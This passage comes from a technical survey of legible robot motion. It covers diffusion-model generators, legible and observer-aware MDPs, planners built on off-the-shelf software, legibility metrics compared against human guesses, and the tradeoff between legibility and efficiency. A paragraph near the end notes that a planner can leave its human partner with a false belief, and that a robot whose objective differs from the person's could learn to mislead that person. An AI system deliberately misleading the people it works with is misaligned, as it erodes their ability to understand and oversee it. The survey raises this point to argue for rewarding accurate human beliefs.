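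The results were weaker in a simulated kitchen, where legibility meant handling the object that distinguished one task from another as early as possible. In the hardest version, Legibility Diffuser scored 0.26, the unguided model 0.22 and an ideal policy 0.73. The demonstrations always handled the objects in the same order, and few went straight to the distinguishing object, so the method had few clear examples to imitate. No observers judged the motion. The score for the block task is based on distance from the wrong block, so it shows that the arm stayed farther from that block but not whether people understood the robot's goal sooner.

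### Motion with an adjustable amount of legibility

Legibility Diffuser always aims for the most legible motion available. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* introduces Legibility Modulator, which takes the desired legibility as an input between −1 (most ambiguous) and 1 (most legible). It is trained on smooth curves generated to deviate from the straight path in many ways. To label them, the method centers a bell-shaped distribution on each goal and computes, at every point in space, the probability of the true goal relative to the others. A curve scores well if its early points lie where that probability is high. The method then ranks the curves and spreads the ranks evenly from −1 to 1.

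One diffusion model takes the start, the goal, a map of these probabilities and the legibility label, and learns to draw a path of eight points. A second learns to convert that path into robot actions. At the highest setting in a simulated three-dimensional reach, the combined system scored 3.88 for distance from the wrong target, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser, 3.05 for an unguided model and 3.94 for the best demonstration. The robot always reached its goal, and the paths became steadily more legible as the setting increased.

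The meaning of the middle setting, 0, is less certain. The paper describes it as maximally predictable, but it is only the middle rank in the training set, and the ranking does not ensure that the middle path is the most efficient. The experiments took place entirely in simulation, with no human observers.

In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) use the scene to choose between legible and efficient motion, so a person doesn't have to. They trained an ordinary diffusion model on 200 demonstrations and froze it. Then they trained two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. A third network supplies both with a description of where the goals are. Before moving, the robot draws an ellipse around the region between itself and its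 goal. If another object is inside the ellipse, the legible add-on steers the motion. Otherwise, the efficient one does.

The researchers scored each movement on its distance from the wrong goal and its efficiency. They gave efficiency more weight the farther apart the two goals were.

| Reaching for a block, in simulation | Ambiguous scenes | Clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model without guidance | 0.52 | 0.61 |
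| Legibility Diffuser | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Style-conditioned model | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The style-conditioned model loses a little legibility in ambiguous scenes but saves a good deal of effort in clear ones. A simulated mobile robot produced the same pattern. But the combined score rewards the same switch that the method makes, so its advantage in clear scenes is unsurprising. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues leave a user study of whether people notice the difference to future work. They ran the system on a real arm, where generating a movement took about five seconds.

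### Legibility one decision at a time

A robot that clears a table or drives through a building makes a series of decisions, each with an uncertain outcome. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

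To make the policy legible, a designer can replace the task's reward with a reward for being understood. In the legible MDP that *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) applies to teams, the reward for taking action a in state x is the probability an observer would then give the true goal:

r(x, a) = P(G* | x, a) = P(a | x, G*) P(G*) / Σ P(a | x, G) P(G).

The sum runs over all the goals. With equal priors, P(G*) and P(G) cancel. The noisily rational model can supply P(a | x, G), the probability that a robot pursuing goal G takes action a. To compute it, the software first solves one ordinary MDP per goal to find how good each action is for that goal.

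In one example, the hand moves on a grid, with the tissue two squares to the right and ten ahead, and the cup two squares to the left and ten ahead. Moving ahead and moving right are equally good ways to approach the tissue, so we can give each a probability of 0.45 and give moving left 0.10. For the cup, the probabilities of left and right are swapped. Moving ahead then scores 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.50, and moving right scores 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82, so a legible policy goes right first. The trip takes twelve moves in any order, which shows that when several plans are equally short, the robot can be legible without taking a longer path.

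The reward depends only on the current state and action, so the legible problem is an MDP with the same states as the original, and standard software can solve it. However, this assumes an observer with no memory, who judges every action as if it were the first. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) also evaluates actions one at a time, but it starts from the robot's ordinary policy and adds a preference for actions that bring the observer's estimate closer to the policy the robot is actually following. This changes the robot's behavior mainly in states where its usual action would be just as likely under another policy.

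### Planning with the observer's belief

A planner needs a larger model if the observer remembers everything. The observer-aware MDP, which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021, tracks the probability the observer assigns to each possible goal. As Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) describe it in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, the planner solves an MDP for each goal and turns the solution into a noisily rational policy, which represents how the observer expects a robot with that goal to act. After every action, the planner uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the observer's belief. The designer can make the reward depend on this belief in any way. For legibility, the reward is a penalty that grows with the distance between the observer's belief and complete certainty about the true goal. Other rewards make the same planner produce predictable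 or explicable behavior.

This flexibility makes the problem much harder to solve, because the best action now depends on both the robot's position and the observer's belief. Beliefs vary continuously, so even a small grid has infinitely many combinations of position and belief. The value of a combination can also jump when the belief changes slightly, so the planner cannot use the usual shortcut of estimating one belief's value from its neighbors.

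Deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited and the observer follows Bayes' rule. This means the problem is among the hardest solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

Lepers and colleagues extended the model to observers who see only part of what happens. The robot knows what the observer can see and uses this to plan its appearances. They also let what the observer is guessing change over time, so the model can handle a robot that switches goals or an observer who tries to guess each next move. The extension has the same theoretical complexity as the original model. Their solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each combination it visits and narrows the gap between them, with a time limit of one hour.

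The algorithm was tested in small mazes. In one, the robot could be heading for any of three goals, and the observer could see only one row of cells. A robot heading for the left goal went to the leftmost visible cell and returned to it several times before moving on, because each appearance made the observer more certain of its goal. In another maze, where the observer noticed the robot only half the time, the robot chose a longer route with more visible cells.

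These plans did much better than the paper's baseline, a noisily rational robot that ignores the observer. For the left goal in the first maze, the penalty was 3.59, compared with 6.76 for the baseline. A robot that simply takes the best route is a fairer comparison, and its penalty was 4.12. The legible plan's penalty was 13 percent lower than that, but its movement cost was 0.15 instead of 0.13. The gain also depends on the observer interpreting the repeated appearances according to Bayes' rule, and a real person might well conclude that the robot was stuck.

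The mazes also showed why a reward for being understood needs a separate penalty on movement. Once the observer is nearly certain, that reward penalizes each step so little that the robot has little reason to finish. In a test of predictability without the movement penalty, the best policy was to choose "down" forever in a corner, because the observer could always guess the next action. Lepers and colleagues added a small penalty for every move to make the robot reach its goal.

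### Legible plans from ordinary planning software

In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström use an existing planner instead of building a special solver. Their method works on any problem written in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems through actions, their preconditions and their effects. The planner first generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The method then scores each plan, subtracts a penalty for length, and keeps the plan with the highest result.

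The method scores a plan one action at a time. After each action, it takes every candidate goal and divides the cost of the best plan for that goal by the cost of the best plan that also includes the actions so far. A ratio of 1 means those actions are perfectly efficient for that goal, and a lower ratio means they waste effort. The noisily rational model converts the ratios into probabilities, and the score reflects how close these come to certainty about the true goal, averaged over the plan.

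Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning domains, each with ten problems and four candidate goals per problem. Without a penalty for length, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the most efficient plans but 2.09 times as long. A small penalty reduced these ratios to 1.16 and 1.36, and a larger one brought both close to 1.

The results behind these averages varied widely between domains. With an observer who saw every action, plans for a delivery problem became about three times as legible and three times as long. Plans for stacking blocks became 2.4 times as legible but more than six times as long. In a third domain, intrusion detection, no plan was more legible than the lowest-cost one. The very long plans contained loops of actions that kept raising the score, much like the robot that kept returning to the visible cell. These gains were calculated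 with a model of the observer, and Persiani and Hellström left it to future work to test whether people judge the plans the same way.

### Knowledge, speed and the number of goals

| Method | What it must know in advance | When the computation happens | Effect of adding a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient optimization | The cost function C and the positions of the goals | Before each movement, over many iterations | One more cost to evaluate at every waypoint |
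| Learning from reactions | A shared task with a measurable result | During live trials with people | More movements to practice |
| Legibility Diffuser | Varied demonstrations, the true goal and an opposing goal | During the movement, in batches of actions | One more noise estimate for each extra opposing goal |
| Legibility Modulator | Goal positions and paths with legibility labels | Before and during the movement | A new map of the same size |
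| Style-conditioned model | Goal positions and demonstrations ranked by style | About five seconds per movement | A larger input, which means retraining |
| Legible MDP | States, actions, their outcomes and a reward for each goal | Beforehand, after which the robot looks up each action | One more MDP to solve |
| Observer-aware MDP | The same, plus how the observer updates beliefs | Beforehand, with a one-hour limit for small mazes | A belief with one more dimension |
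| Off-the-shelf planner | A PDDL description and the candidate goals | Before the first action | More planning problems to solve for every plan |

Learning from observers' reactions is the only method that needs neither a description of the possible goals nor examples of how to reach them. For every other method, someone has to decide which goals an observer might think the robot has. If they leave out a cup, for example, nothing in the planner keeps the robot from appearing to reach for it.

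Adding goals takes little extra computation in gradient optimization, since the work grows in proportion to their number. The off-the-shelf planner's work also grows proportionally, but it needs much more computation to begin with. With 200 plans of fifteen actions each and four goals, it must solve about 12,000 planning problems, and each further goal adds another 3,000. The evidence on learned generators comes almost entirely from scenes with two goals. The style-conditioned model has been tested only with two, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues list larger numbers as future work.

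Speed matters most when a person steers an arm with a joystick, because a five-second wait after every push would make the help useless. A legible MDP suits this situation better because the software computes the whole policy beforehand. But the designer has to list every possible state, which is easy for a grid and much harder for a seven-joint arm above a cluttered table.

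## How legibility is measured

Most of the gains in the previous section were calculated with formulas, because few of the planners had been tested with human observers. A score computed from an observer model predicts how soon people will recognize the robot's goal. Papers use "legibility" for both this score and measurements of how soon people actually recognize the goal, but a robot can do well on one and badly on the other.

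### The time-weighted score

The standard computed score is the probability of the true goal averaged over the movement, with early moments weighted more. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner maximizes this score. Three moments of the reach to the tissue are enough to show how it works. Each moment's weight is the fraction of the movement still to come. On the detour, the hand passes (3, 5) halfway through the movement.

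| Moment | Weight | Probability of the tissue, direct path | Probability of the tissue, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| One half | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Three quarters | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Multiplying each probability by its weight, adding the results and dividing by the total weight of 1.5 gives

direct path: (0.75 × 0.56 + 0.50 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.85) / 1.5 ≈ 0.65

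detour: (0.75 × 0.68 + 0.50 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.93) / 1.5 ≈ 0.79.

Motion that gave no information would score 0.5 here, because there are two equally likely goals. With four goals it would score 0.25, so scores from scenes with different numbers of objects are not comparable. The score also does not depend on how long the movement lasts. If the cost function is path length, a reach that takes ten seconds scores the same as one that follows the same path in two, although the person waits five times as long. An average also does not show how the probability changes during the motion. A motion that kept the probability at 0.65 throughout would tie with the direct path, which leaves the observer almost certain of the goal by the end.

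Computed legibility is also one of the features that the model in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses to infer a person's goal from how they correct a robot arm.

Some researchers use a simpler score based on distance. At each step, the version in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* squares the distance between the hand and the wrong object, divides by the step number, and adds the result to the total. Treating the three moments above as steps 1, 2 and 3 gives about 86 for the direct path and 102 for the detour, so this score also favors the detour. But the formula omits the true goal. A hand that backed straight away from the table to (0, −2.5) would score 160 on the first step alone, even though it would still be equally far from both objects and an observer would have learned nothing about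 the goal.

### Asking people to name the goal

In the 2013 reaching study, participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. A correct answer earned more points the earlier it came, and a wrong answer earned zero. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that zero is too harsh, because a person who guessed wrong would still have known the target once the hand arrived, and because half of all guesses between two objects would be right even before the hand moves.

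They therefore also estimated the probability of a correct guess at every moment. Each participant's estimate starts at 0.5, moves in a straight line to 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, and then moves in a straight line to 1 at the end of the movement. Someone who guesses wrong a quarter of the way through scores 0 at that moment and 0.5 midway between then and the end. Averaged over participants, the legible paths scored higher at all times, so their advantage did not come from the harsh scoring.

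Other weaknesses are harder to correct. The stopping time depends on how cautious a person is as well as on how clear the motion is, and someone who guesses at once has an even chance of a nearly perfect score. The method also records nothing after the answer. Dragan and Srinivasa had this problem when they tested increasingly exaggerated paths for the dot on the screen. On the most exaggerated paths, most people answered almost immediately, so the score could not show whether the middle of the movement was confusing. In a follow-up, they showed 90 people the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal, rate their confidence from 1 to 7, and rate how strongly they believed that the robot was heading for neither object. The answers revealed confusion that was not visible in the stopping times.

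Asking everyone to guess the robot's goal at the same moment removes differences in caution, but the result then depends on the moment chosen. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, showed people clips that ended 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the way through a reach. For one path, accuracy dipped at the halfway point, so a study that tested only that point would have underrated the path's legibility. Each participant saw all four clips of a path in order, so people may have stuck to an earlier guess.

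Accuracy alone also doesn't distinguish motion that people read correctly but late from motion that leads them early and confidently to the wrong goal. A user who is unsure will probably keep hold of the joystick, while one who is confidently wrong may fight a correct movement. Confidence ratings can separate these two failures, but only alongside the answers, because a high average could mean that everyone was sure of the wrong object. Dragan and Srinivasa counted confidence in a wrong answer as negative. If participants can't choose an answer such as "neither", a person who thinks the robot has broken down must still name an object, and with two objects will be right half the time.

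Under shared autonomy, the person must judge from the robot's motion which goal it has inferred. If the robot has inferred the person's goal correctly, the person can give the right answer by naming that goal, without understanding the motion. Trials in which the robot infers the wrong goal are therefore more informative.

### Measuring during a shared task

Coordination time is the time from the start of the robot's motion until the person correctly infers its goal. Nobody can observe the inference directly, so researchers look for an action that depends on it. Persiani and Hellström describe an experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act according to the goal they predicted for the robot. This is closer to real assistance than watching a video, because the person has something else to do and a reason to be quick. But the measured time includes deciding what to do and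 starting to move. People may also hesitate for some time after they know the goal, or rush and act on a guess that happens to be right.

When a person and a robot meet in a corridor, the person may never name a goal or reach for anything. Goyal and colleagues instead measured when the two had settled how to pass each other. At every moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. With Δp as the difference between their positions and Δv as the difference between their velocities, the predicted time until they are closest is

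τ = max(0, −Δp · Δv / |Δv|²),

and the predicted clearance is |Δp + τΔv|. The researchers then found the earliest moment from which this clearance stayed at or above 0.8 meters until the two passed. Conflict-resolution time is the interval between that moment and the closest point of the encounter. If the predicted clearance rises from 0.3 to 0.9 meters two seconds before they pass and stays there, it is two seconds. A longer time is better, whereas a shorter coordination time is better.

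The choice of 0.8 meters seems to matter little, since the navigation methods ranked the same for thresholds between 0.6 and 1.0 meters. A more serious problem is that the robot can produce a good result by itself, because moving aside early increases the clearance even if the person isn't looking at the robot. Goyal and colleagues therefore also estimated robot responsibility, the share of the avoidance that came from the robot's changes of velocity. The methods with long conflict-resolution times generally had a higher robot share, so their advantage cannot come entirely from people understanding the robot sooner. But the robot's average share never exceeded about a quarter, so people still did most of the avoiding.

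Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect. In the same corridor study, participants rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go." Ratings did not differ significantly between five navigation methods, although average conflict-resolution times ranged from 0.08 to 1.63 seconds. This may be partly because the statement is about where the robot is going, not which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues turned to conflict-resolution time only after seeing these results, so that measure needs confirmation in a study that plans to use it from the start.

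Ratings also became less informative when people were distracted. In a second study, participants listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. They rated all the navigation methods similarly, but their movements still differed between methods. A questionnaire records what people noticed and remembered, and people can adjust to a robot's path without noticing much about it.

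### Testing a planner with its own observer model

A planner that maximizes a legibility score will do well on that score. If the observer model behind the score differs from real people, the planner may find paths that score well but are unclear to people, and a test that uses the same model cannot detect this. Adding a second formula helps only if it is based on different assumptions.

The evaluation of Legibility Modulator, a recent example, involved no people. It relied on the distance score and a version of the score used to label the training paths, both of which depend only on where the hand is relative to the blocks. The evaluation fairly tested the generator, showing that it produces the kind of path it was trained to produce, but did not test legibility.

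Learning the observer model from data does not by itself solve this problem. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that learns an observer model from the kind of data that user studies collect. Its tests measured how closely the learned model reproduced several handwritten observer models. The results show that the method can represent those models, but not that any of them resembles a person. Pagliarani and colleagues propose fitting a model of people's expectations to demonstrations and corrections. They call the resulting predictability estimates proxies, which researchers should test under new conditions and compare with people's reports and behavior.

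A user study avoids this circularity, although the researchers still choose the scene, the paths and the competing method. In the study for *Legibot* (2024), a planner for service robots, 132 online participants watched videos from two observers' viewpoints. The videos compared the planner's paths with paths planned for the task alone. Such a comparison can show that a legibility term helps in the chosen scenes. But as Wallkötter and colleagues point out, studies of this type often test a single movement between two fixed points, which provides little evidence about the rest of the robot's workspace. Comparing many methods this way is also slow, since ten methods would require 45 pairwise experiments.

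### Computed scores against human guesses

Wallkötter and colleagues proposed collecting human guesses once and using them to test any number of legibility scores. They designed a set of paths by hand, without optimizing them for any score, and asked people to guess the target in each clip. The proportion of correct guesses was the human measure of legibility. They then calculated ten scores from six earlier papers for the same clips and checked whether each score ranked the clips in the same order as the human measure.

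In the first scenario, 640 people watched a real arm reach for one of three objects along eight different paths. The rank correlations between the scores and the human results were around 0.5 in size, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The score that Busch and colleagues had used to train their humanoid robot did best, but it had an unfair advantage because it includes people's actual guesses. The best purely computed score compared the direction of the hand's movement with the direction of the goal.

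Even the correlation of 0.5 may be inflated. The analysis pooled clips of different lengths, and people generally guess better when they have seen more of a movement, so a formula that measured only the hand's progress would also correlate with their answers. The same effect worked against scores that penalize long paths, and their correlations were negative.

The second scenario avoided this by stopping every clip halfway, but it used only two paths. A simulated arm reached for one of four cubes, and 102 people watched from one of three angles. Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with their answers, because the straight path scored higher but people found the other one clearer. With only two paths, one such disagreement makes the correlation negative, so the result is weak evidence against the score in general. The viewing angle also affected people's answers, and most of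 the formulas don't account for it. Wallkötter and colleagues used each formula with its published settings, and tuning might have improved the results. Their study is too small to rank the formulas reliably, but it gives good reason to doubt that people would notice the difference when one motion scores slightly higher than another.

The researchers published their paths so that others could test new scores on them, but the field has not adopted a common benchmark. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* calls reaching for one of two blocks a standard benchmark, but the groups that use this task do not share paths, a scale or a set of human answers. On simulated versions of the task, Legibility Diffuser scored 1.14 in its own paper and 3.85 in the later one, because only one paper rescaled the distance score.

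### Language models as observers

Human guesses are expensive to collect, so a robot designer might use a language model in place of human observers. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. They gave GPT-4 text descriptions of 20 situations and asked whether a human observer would find the robot's behavior legible or see one of three related properties in it. One hundred people answered the same questions. GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly from theirs, although 20 situations are too few to rule out a real difference.

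The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer. GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 situations. In a video version of one situation, with the robot blurred out, 15 of 20 people answered correctly. Irrelevant details, such as a label on the robot that read "Not a Legible Agent", also lowered GPT-4's accuracy. People who watched a robot with an unreadably small label were almost unaffected.

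GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so these failures may not recur. The test is still useful for any simulated observer, which has to work out what the person can see as well as what the robot is doing. More recently, *RoboWorM* (2026) compared vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, with human raters as judges of generated robot videos. The models often missed fine details of space and timing. Details of this kind distinguish a legible reach from a direct one, although the videos were not tests of legibility.

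## The tradeoff between legibility and efficiency

Legible motion usually takes the robot longer, so a designer has to decide how large a detour to allow. In the tissue example, the benefit shrinks quickly as the detour grows. The hand again starts at (0, 0), with the tissue at (2, 10) and the cup at (−2, 10), and a third path swings out as far as (5, 5). The example assumes the hand moves one unit per second and the person acts once they are 80 percent sure of the goal.

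| Path through | Length | Increase | Probability of the tissue at that point | Time until 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), the straight path | 10.20 | 0% | 0.68 | 7.0 s |
| (3, 5) | 10.93 | 7% | 0.88 | 4.6 s |
| (5, 5) | 12.90 | 27% | 0.94 | 3.9 s |

The detour through (3, 5) adds 0.73 units and raises the probability by 0.20. Going out to (5, 5) adds another 1.97 units and raises it by 0.06, so each unit of this extra length raises the probability about a ninth as much.

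The smallest detours gain the most legibility for the length they add. The straight path is the shortest one, so bending it slightly adds almost nothing to its length. Moving the midpoint from (1, 5) to (1.5, 5) makes the path 0.5 percent longer and raises the probability from 0.68 to 0.75. With wider detours, the length grows faster while the probability approaches a ceiling. The cup and the tissue are 4 units apart, so the cup can be at most 4 units farther from the hand than the tissue is. Under this cost function, the probability therefore cannot exceed 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98.

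### A weight or a cap

Many planners add a weighted legibility term to the task objective. The hallway robot that Goyal and colleagues built minimizes

J = a_F J_F + a_L J_L,

where J_F covers safety, efficiency and obstacle avoidance. J_L is the negative of the probability that a pedestrian gives to the robot's true intention, with early moments counting more. The ratio of a_L to a_F works as a price, since it determines how much task cost the robot will accept for a given gain in probability. Suppose a planner minimizes path length minus w times the probability in the table. It prefers the detour through (3, 5) to the straight path once w exceeds about 3.6, but it chooses (5, 5) only when w is above 31.

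Alternatively, the planner can maximize legibility under a cap on cost, C[ξ] ≤ β, where β is the highest cost allowed (some versions of the noisily rational model use β for a coefficient instead). With a cap of 11 units, the planner would choose (3, 5) from the three paths in the table.

Capping the cost and penalizing it are closely related. In Dragan and Srinivasa's algorithm, the cap has no effect until the path reaches it. From then on, each step follows the gradient of Legibility − λC, so the cap acts like a penalty on the cost C. The planner computes λ itself. It removes the part of each step that would raise the cost, so the path moves along the limit, and it corrects any small overshoot.

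A cap and a weight behave differently when the scene changes. If the tissue and the cup were at (8, 10) and (−8, 10), the straight path would already give the tissue a probability above 0.99 at the path's midpoint. A planner with a cap would still use all the extra effort it was allowed for a tiny gain, while a planner with a moderate weight would stay close to the straight line. However, a weight does not limit the effort a path can take, and it is hard to choose because it converts probabilities into units of effort. Goyal and colleagues tuned each of their controllers separately. Jain and colleagues chose the weights on CoMOTO's five costs by trial. They left out the penalty λC because another of the five costs already kept the arm near its ordinary path.

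A designer can also adjust the tradeoff to the scene. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest choosing β according to how legible the most predictable path already is. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation planner by Bastarache and colleagues that gives legibility more weight in ambiguous situations and efficiency more weight elsewhere. The style-conditioned model of Jacquet Crétides and colleagues switches between legible and efficient motion. Its separate scores for legibility and efficiency, both scaled to the range of the training demonstrations, show how much efficiency each method gives up.

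| Reaching for a block, in simulation | Distance from the wrong block, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model without guidance | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Style-conditioned model | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Legibility Diffuser keeps the arm farthest from the wrong block, but its paths are nearly as inefficient as the worst demonstration, and it loses efficiency even where the goal is obvious. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to reimplement the method and choose its settings, so milder settings might have reduced efficiency less.

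### The trust region

A cap on the motion's cost is useful even if the robot has plenty of time, because a planner that maximizes legibility without one can produce arbitrarily strange motion. The observer model only compares the goals with one another, so even a very wasteful path counts as evidence for the tissue if it would be a still more wasteful way to reach the cup. Dragan and Srinivasa show that, for the squared-speed cost, the planner can therefore always increase legibility by bending the path further away from the cup, and the cost can grow without limit.

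A real observer would stop making this comparison long before then and might decide that the robot had broken down or was doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore call the cap a trust region, meaning the range of paths within which they trust the observer model. They stress that the cap keeps the planner away from paths where the model fails but does not correct the model.

To find the edge of this region, the researchers generated seven paths for the dot on the screen. One was the most predictable path, and the other six had caps (β) that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people through Mechanical Turk and kept 297 responses after discarding incomplete ones and those from people who failed an attention question. Each person watched a video of one path, slowed to 28 seconds, and stopped the video when they knew the goal. The researchers expected legibility to rise with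 β and then fall.

Legibility rose with β at first, and the average score was highest at 40. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. The choice of β accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 2 percent in the earlier study of two hand-designed paths. Scores leveled off after 40 rather than falling as expected, and the path at 320 still scored higher than the one at 10.

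Confidence fell only in the follow-up, in which people judged the first half of a path. They were more confident at 40 than at 0 or 320. People who saw the path at 320 also believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001). The abstract of Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* is describing this follow-up when it reports that confidence drops outside the trust region.

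Past a certain point, then, more exaggeration makes the motion less efficient and also leaves people less sure, so there is no tradeoff left to make. The study does not establish where that point lies for other robots. The value of 40 is in units of C for one scene, and since the caps doubled each time, the best one could easily be 30 or 60. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that a human figure would need a smaller cap, because people have firm expectations of how humans move. The cap could fail in another way for the robot HERB. It limits departures from the path that is efficient by the software's measure, and many people did not expect HERB to take that path.

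### When a slower robot makes a faster team

Path length measures only the robot's effort, but the person's time also matters. Suppose the person will take whichever object the robot leaves, and needs 5 seconds to do so once they are 80 percent sure which object the robot is reaching for. If the robot reaches straight for the tissue, it finishes after 10.2 seconds and the person after 12.0. With the detour through (3, 5), the robot finishes after 10.9 seconds and the person after 9.6, so the whole job ends about a second sooner. With the detour through (5, 5), the person finishes after 8.9 seconds but the robot needs 12.9, so the team is slower than with the straight path.

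To state the condition in general, let R be the robot's finishing time on the direct path, W the time at which the person knows the goal, and H the time they then need. If the two work in parallel, the job ends at whichever is later, R or W + H. A detour that adds D to the robot's time and lets the person start sooner makes the team faster only if

R + D < W + H.

The detour must take less time than the robot would otherwise spend waiting for the person to finish. That wait is 1.8 seconds in the example, which is long enough for the smaller detour (0.7 seconds) but not the larger one (2.7 seconds). If the person's part took only 3 seconds, the robot would finish last even on the straight path, and any detour would delay the team.

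The calculation is different under shared autonomy, where the person and the robot work on a single reach. A detour makes every correct reach longer and saves time only when the robot has inferred the wrong goal and the person notices sooner. If the robot is wrong with probability q and noticing early saves K seconds of correction, the detour breaks even when its added time D equals qK. With K at 4 seconds, the detour through (3, 5) saves time overall if the robot is wrong in more than about 18 percent of reaches. For the detour through (5, 5), the threshold is 68 percent.

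Legible assistance will often take longer to complete a task. A designer may still accept the delay, because a user with a motor impairment who recognizes the robot's goal sooner can let go of the joystick sooner. Completion times don't measure this reduction in effort.

Delay also does more harm when the environment keeps changing. In the simulated teams of *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, a legible leader saved the team steps in most tests with stationary targets. It didn't help when the team chased prey across the larger grids, possibly because the prey used the extra time to cluster.

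### A separate term or a consequence of the task

The calculation for the two parallel jobs contains no legibility term. A planner that minimized the team's finishing time, given that the person would act at 80 percent, would choose the detour through (3, 5) if the person's part took 5 seconds and the straight path if it took 3 seconds. Dragan favors this approach in principle. The robot plans for how its actions will change what the person believes and therefore does, and it communicates whenever that helps the task.

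Such a robot doesn't need a weight, whereas a planner with a fixed weight would make the same detour whether the person needed 3 seconds or 5. The robot would also determine what to communicate. In the hallway experiment of Goyal and colleagues, people walked more smoothly with terms for the passing side than with no legibility term, but a term that rewarded the robot for revealing its destination brought no such improvement. A planner that predicted the pedestrian's response could find that only the passing side affects where they walk.

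In some tasks, communicating is hard to separate from acting. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025) concerns a robot and a person carrying an object together around obstacles. Each movement of the load brings it closer to its destination and also suggests which way the robot intends to go around the obstacles.

Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, built a planner that can work either way. One agent knows its own goal and its partner has to infer it. The informed agent minimizes

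ρ₁ · (task cost) + ρ₂ · (error in the partner's estimate),

and it plans ahead for how its actions will change that estimate and how the partner will respond. Setting ρ₂ to zero removes the explicit reward for being understood.

In a simulated test of this setting, a person and a robot move a table. The person is the informed agent, and the robot has to learn the table angle the person wants. The table started at about 35 degrees, and the robot initially believed the person wanted an angle close to 6 degrees. When the person wanted 63 degrees, the planner corrected the robot's belief because doing so reduced the task cost. When the person wanted 17 degrees, the planner put less effort into correcting the belief because the table was already fairly close to that angle. The task cost was still lower than with a method that ignored the robot's learning, but the robot's belief became accurate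 more slowly.

The second case is a good argument for an explicit term. The planner left its partner with a false belief because correcting it was not worth the effort for that task. A person supervising a robot may need an accurate belief for other reasons, such as to object, to feel at ease, or to predict what the robot will do in the next task. A planner that minimizes task cost will not meet these needs unless the cost includes them.

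Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an informed agent with ρ₂ at zero can do better than it would if its partner knew its goal. The partner in this proof starts with a correct estimate, so the agent gains by making that estimate wrong. This cannot happen if the two share an objective and already coordinate as well as possible, but a robot whose objective differs from the person's could learn to mislead them in this way. Rewarding the robot when the person's beliefs are accurate discourages this, though the robot may still mislead if that reward has a small weight.

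The practical argument for an explicit legibility term is that it demands less of the robot. Dragan lists three obstacles to treating interaction as a full game: solving it takes too much computation, it can have many equilibria when the players' objectives differ, and people don't make everyday decisions that way. Li and colleagues reduce the computation by repeatedly replacing the game with a simpler approximation, and in a task where two robot arms lift a pot, their planner produced each action within a tenth of a second. But the method requires knowing what the partner believes at the start and how the partner learns. An explicit legibility term also requires a model of how people infer goals, but the robot does not have to predict what they will do next.

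For a robot that assists a person, the safer choice for now is probably to plan for the shared task and keep some explicit reward for being understood. That reward may not need much weight. In the pot-lifting task, even a low weight helped the second arm learn the first arm's goal faster than when the first arm ignored its partner's learning. Higher weights made the first arm exaggerate its motion.

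## When the robot's model of its observer is wrong

Every planner described so far depends on a model of the person watching. The standard version, which Dragan and Srinivasa introduced, makes six assumptions:

- The observer expects the robot to minimize the same cost function C that the software uses.
- The observer considers exactly the goals on the software's list.
- The observer can see the whole robot and judge distances correctly.
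- The observer pays attention to the entire movement.
- There is only one observer.
- The observer's expectations do not change with experience.

With a real person at the table, most of these are false to some degree.

### Learning what the observer expects

When people imagined how HERB would reach for an object, they disagreed about what an efficient reach would look like, which showed the problem with C, the robot's model of what its observer considers efficient. Someone who expects the arm to swing out to the right before any reach will learn little from a detour to the right, because they would expect the same detour on the way to the cup.

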